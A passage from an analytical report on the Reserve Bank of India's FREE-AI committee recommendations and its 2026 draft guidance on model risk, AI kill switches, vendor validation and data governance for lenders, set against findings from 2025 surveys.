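The sandbox would give lenders and technology firms computing power, data and ready-made models to test their ideas. This would help small lenders that can't afford their own equipment, a problem the smaller survey respondents described. Unlike the RBI's existing regulatory sandbox, it would not relax any rules or involve real customers.

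Recommendation 3 goes well beyond the survey evidence. The committee proposes "landing zones", shared computing facilities that small institutions would pay for based on use. It also suggests that the RBI set aside ₹5,000 crore initially and ₹1,000 crore a year for five years, a total of ₹10,000 crore, or roughly $1.2 billion (derived). The committee doesn't explain how it arrived at these sums. Part of the money would go to financial technology accelerators and to research combining AI with quantum computing, neither of which appears among the needs that small lenders reported.

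The committee suggests that continuity plans have people check a sample of AI decisions, such as 1%, to catch a decline in a model's performance that might otherwise go unnoticed. This would work better at a large bank than at a small one. At 1%, a lender making 1,000 loans a month would check ten. If the true default rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the expected number of future defaulters among those ten would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and reviewers could easily miss the change.

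Incident reporting goes beyond the gap the survey found, which was in internal processes for handling AI failures. A bank can have a good internal process and still not tell the RBI about its failures, but it needs that process first because it can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. The committee wants regulators to be lenient with institutions that report promptly and fix the problem, an approach it says was inspired by aviation.

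The inventory in recommendation 23 would list each AI system with its purpose, suppliers, risk level and complaints, whereas an audit log records what one system did. Arguably the best evidence for an inventory is that the RBI had to send the supervision survey to hundreds of institutions to find out which of them had AI. The committee also recommended that regulators keep a sector-wide register, possibly by expanding the EmTech Repository.

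### Recommendations with other grounds

Recommendation 4 calls for AI models built in India for the financial sector. The committee argues that general-purpose language models fit Indian laws and financial products poorly, and that domestic models would reduce dependence on foreign infrastructure. The survey offers only limited support for this recommendation. Most respondents used rules or fairly simple machine learning, and their generative AI projects were mostly experiments. Their request for guidance on using outside language models does not show that they wanted an Indian one.

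The committee bases its case for graded liability, recommendation 8, mainly on the nature of AI. It reasons that AI outputs are probabilistic, so even a well-run system will make some errors, and that punishing every error would discourage institutions from using AI. An institution would still have to compensate customers for their losses, but supervisors would treat a first failure more leniently if the institution had followed safeguards such as audits, incident reporting and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

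Respondents had named legal uncertainty as a barrier, which gives this proposal some support. The survey also suggests that if supervisors had made regular audits a condition, at most about 18 of the 127 adopters would have qualified for it in early 2025 (derived).

Several other recommendations have little connection with the published findings. Recommendation 11 concerns training for regulators, who were not among the respondents. Recommendation 13 proposes awards for responsible innovation, and Recommendation 20 proposes red teaming medium-risk and high-risk systems at least twice a year. The survey chapter contains no results on awards or red teaming.

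### Credit underwriting as both low and high risk

The committee's survey chapter lists credit underwriting among the functions that "typically involved lower risks", but the committee's explanation of recommendation 14 gives it as an example of high-risk AI, because errors could significantly affect customers or the financial system.

The survey's broad category, which included software that reads loan documents, explains part of the contradiction. The committee may also have meant different risks in the two chapters. A credit model with plenty of repayment records and a clear outcome to predict can be a low-risk project for the bank's technology department and still seriously harm a borrower it wrongly rejects.

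Under the committee's proposals, high-risk systems would need both detailed internal audits and independent external audits. Credit underwriting alone would put up to about 80 of the 583 reported applications in the high-risk class. If the RBI had followed the survey chapter's description instead, a credit model could have received only a minimal internal audit.

In recommendation 7, the committee proposes lighter compliance for AI that supports financial inclusion, to bring in first-time borrowers. Its example is lending models for small loans, such as those under ₹1 lakh (₹100,000, or roughly $1,200). It would keep basic safeguards, including decisions clear enough to show that no discrimination has occurred. But a model that decides on such loans is also a credit underwriting model, which makes it high risk under recommendation 14, and the committee does not explain which treatment should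 prevail. A wrong rejection may matter most to these borrowers because they have few other places to borrow.

### The slow timetable for controls

Only five of the 26 recommendations (1, 2, 9, 23 and 25) are "short term". They cover shared financial data, the sandbox, a standing committee on AI with a new sector institution, inventories, and public disclosure. The other 21, including those on board policies, model governance and audits, are "medium term", although the survey had found gaps in all three areas.

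The committee doesn't define either term. It suggests that the RBI could set up the sandbox within a year, and it would give institutions two to three years to add AI expertise to their boards.

The order of the committee's recommendations doesn't quite work. Each entry in the short-term inventory should include a risk level based on the board-approved policy, which is a medium-term measure. Institutions would also have to describe their AI governance in annual reports before the committee expected them to have a board policy. Still, there is a case for starting with inventories, because a board can't oversee systems it doesn't know about. Small institutions would also need time to find people who could write a policy and test a model.

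Cost may be another reason for the slower timetable. Chambers' *A Framework for Using AI in the Indian Financial Sector*, a legal commentary, cites preliminary reports that the framework may require significant investment and operational changes, including new governance structures. The committee tried to limit the burden by suggesting that industry bodies draft a template policy for smaller institutions and that audits depend on risk, but institutions would still have to pay for monitoring software and the staff to run it.

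### The 2026 guidance on model risk

The RBI's work on model risk predates the surveys. According to Lokmat Times, the August 2024 draft on credit models would have required a board-approved policy and made the board's risk management committee approve each credit model and later changes to it. The draft was to take effect within three months of being issued.

Nearly two years later, on 24 June 2026, the RBI published a much broader draft covering all models. In its press release, the RBI (2026) named the 2024 draft and the FREE-AI report as background. Neither the press release nor the draft mentions the surveys. The surveys may have influenced the draft through the committee's report, but the RBI had already proposed board policies and board approval of credit models before it had any survey results.

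The June draft addresses most of the control gaps, some more fully than others.

| Gap in the 2025 surveys | The June 2026 draft | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | A board-approved framework for all models, with the board's risk committee approving high-risk ones | How much AI expertise directors need |
| Fairness tests that stopped after development | Validation before and after deployment, and fairness assessments where a model could treat groups unfairly | Which measure of fairness to use |
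| Drift monitoring | Ongoing monitoring of changes in data and in the relationships a model has learned | How often to check |
| Audit logs | A log of changes, versions and approvals, plus documentation that makes AI models traceable | Whether to record every input and output |
| Interpretation tools | Minimum levels of explainability, with extra controls where a model falls short | Which tools to use |
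| Incident processes | Backup arrangements and periodic reviews of incidents and near misses | Whether to report incidents to the RBI |

The incomplete provision on logs matters for rejected borrowers because a record of model versions would show which model was in use on a given date, but not what data it used about a particular applicant. An institution could reasonably conclude that traceability requires records of both, though the RBI does not state this.

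The RBI calls the draft "guidance" and mostly uses "should". If it conflicts with the RBI's binding Directions, the Directions prevail. The draft contains no penalties or start date. Institutions would still have good reason to follow it, because the RBI inspects them.

The guidance applies to 11 types of institution, including regional rural banks and rural co-operative banks, which were probably absent from the supervision survey. It counts some spreadsheets as models, so a co-operative bank that correctly reported using no AI in 2025 might still have to validate a spreadsheet it uses to price loans. The guidance covers financial technology firms only if they hold a licence of a listed type, but it would affect the others indirectly when they supply models to lenders.

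The draft also offers a way to resolve the contradiction over credit underwriting. Institutions would sort models into risk tiers by importance, complexity and other factors, and simplicity should not disproportionately lower the tier of a highly important model. A simple scorecard that decides thousands of loans would therefore rank high, while software that copies payslips into a form could rank lower.

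The 2026 version covers far more models than the 2024 draft but requires less of boards for each one. The risk committee has to approve only high-risk models, and the institution can delegate approval of the rest. That makes sense for a large bank, whose directors could otherwise spend meeting time approving minor changes to marketing models.

An institution would have to arrange independent validation of a model it bought from an outside vendor, even if the vendor had already certified it. The contract should require the vendor to provide enough technical documentation for that validation and should give the institution and the RBI audit rights. If a vendor won't disclose enough about its AI, the institution should reduce the risk in other ways, for example by limiting how it uses the model.

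These requirements would be hardest to meet for small lenders, which buy technology because they lack specialists. The validator must be independent of the people who develop, own or use the model, so a lender with one data analyst would need someone else to do the validation. The RBI allows for differences in size and complexity, but doesn't specify whether several small banks could share a validator.

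Under the draft, institutions should have ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements". Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) described this as a rule that no AI model should operate unless the institution can shut it down immediately, but the draft sets no time limit. The committee had used stronger language in 2025, writing that institutions should be able to instantly terminate AI systems that risked significant harm.

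A bank that turns off a faulty fraud model during a busy evening can't ask staff to read every payment, so it needs a simpler set of rules ready to take over. The draft asks separately, under continuity planning, for backups such as manual work or a substitute model.

Under the draft, the institution is accountable for what its models do, and its board is responsible for overseeing the framework that governs them. ThePrint reported, less precisely, that the draft puts responsibility for AI-driven decisions squarely on boards.

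EconoTimes' account of the final guidance of 3 December 2026 matches the June draft on the institutions covered, risk tiers, approval of high-risk models, independent validation of vendors' models and the power to deactivate AI. The basic approach therefore seems not to have changed after the consultation, although the RBI may have changed details that EconoTimes doesn't describe, such as drift monitoring and vendor contracts. EconoTimes gives no start date for the guidance. It reports that the RBI again referred to the 2024 draft and the FREE-AI report, and that more AI-specific requirements may follow.

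### The draft on data governance

In July 2026 the RBI published a separate draft on data governance, the subject of recommendation 15. According to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026), the draft would require regulated entities to set up a board-level Data Governance Committee and keep a "single source of truth" for each data element. Business Today reported that the draft rules covered commercial banks, NBFCs, co-operative banks and all-India financial institutions. The draft was not binding when the RBI released it, and comments were open until 17 August.

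A single source of truth means one authoritative version of each piece of information. Suppose a borrower's monthly income is ₹30,000 in the loan system and ₹45,000 in the marketing database. Even a sound credit model could misjudge her if it was trained on data from one and later given data from the other. An agreed source would remove the inconsistency, but someone would still have to check that the chosen figure was right.

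ANI reported that the draft also covers data quality and data sharing with third parties. Both topics are relevant to the fragmented data policies and hard-to-use older systems that institutions described in 2025. However, the draft extends well beyond AI and treats data governance as part of an institution's overall risk management. The model-risk draft deals more directly with unrepresentative training data, which it says institutions should address in their AI models.
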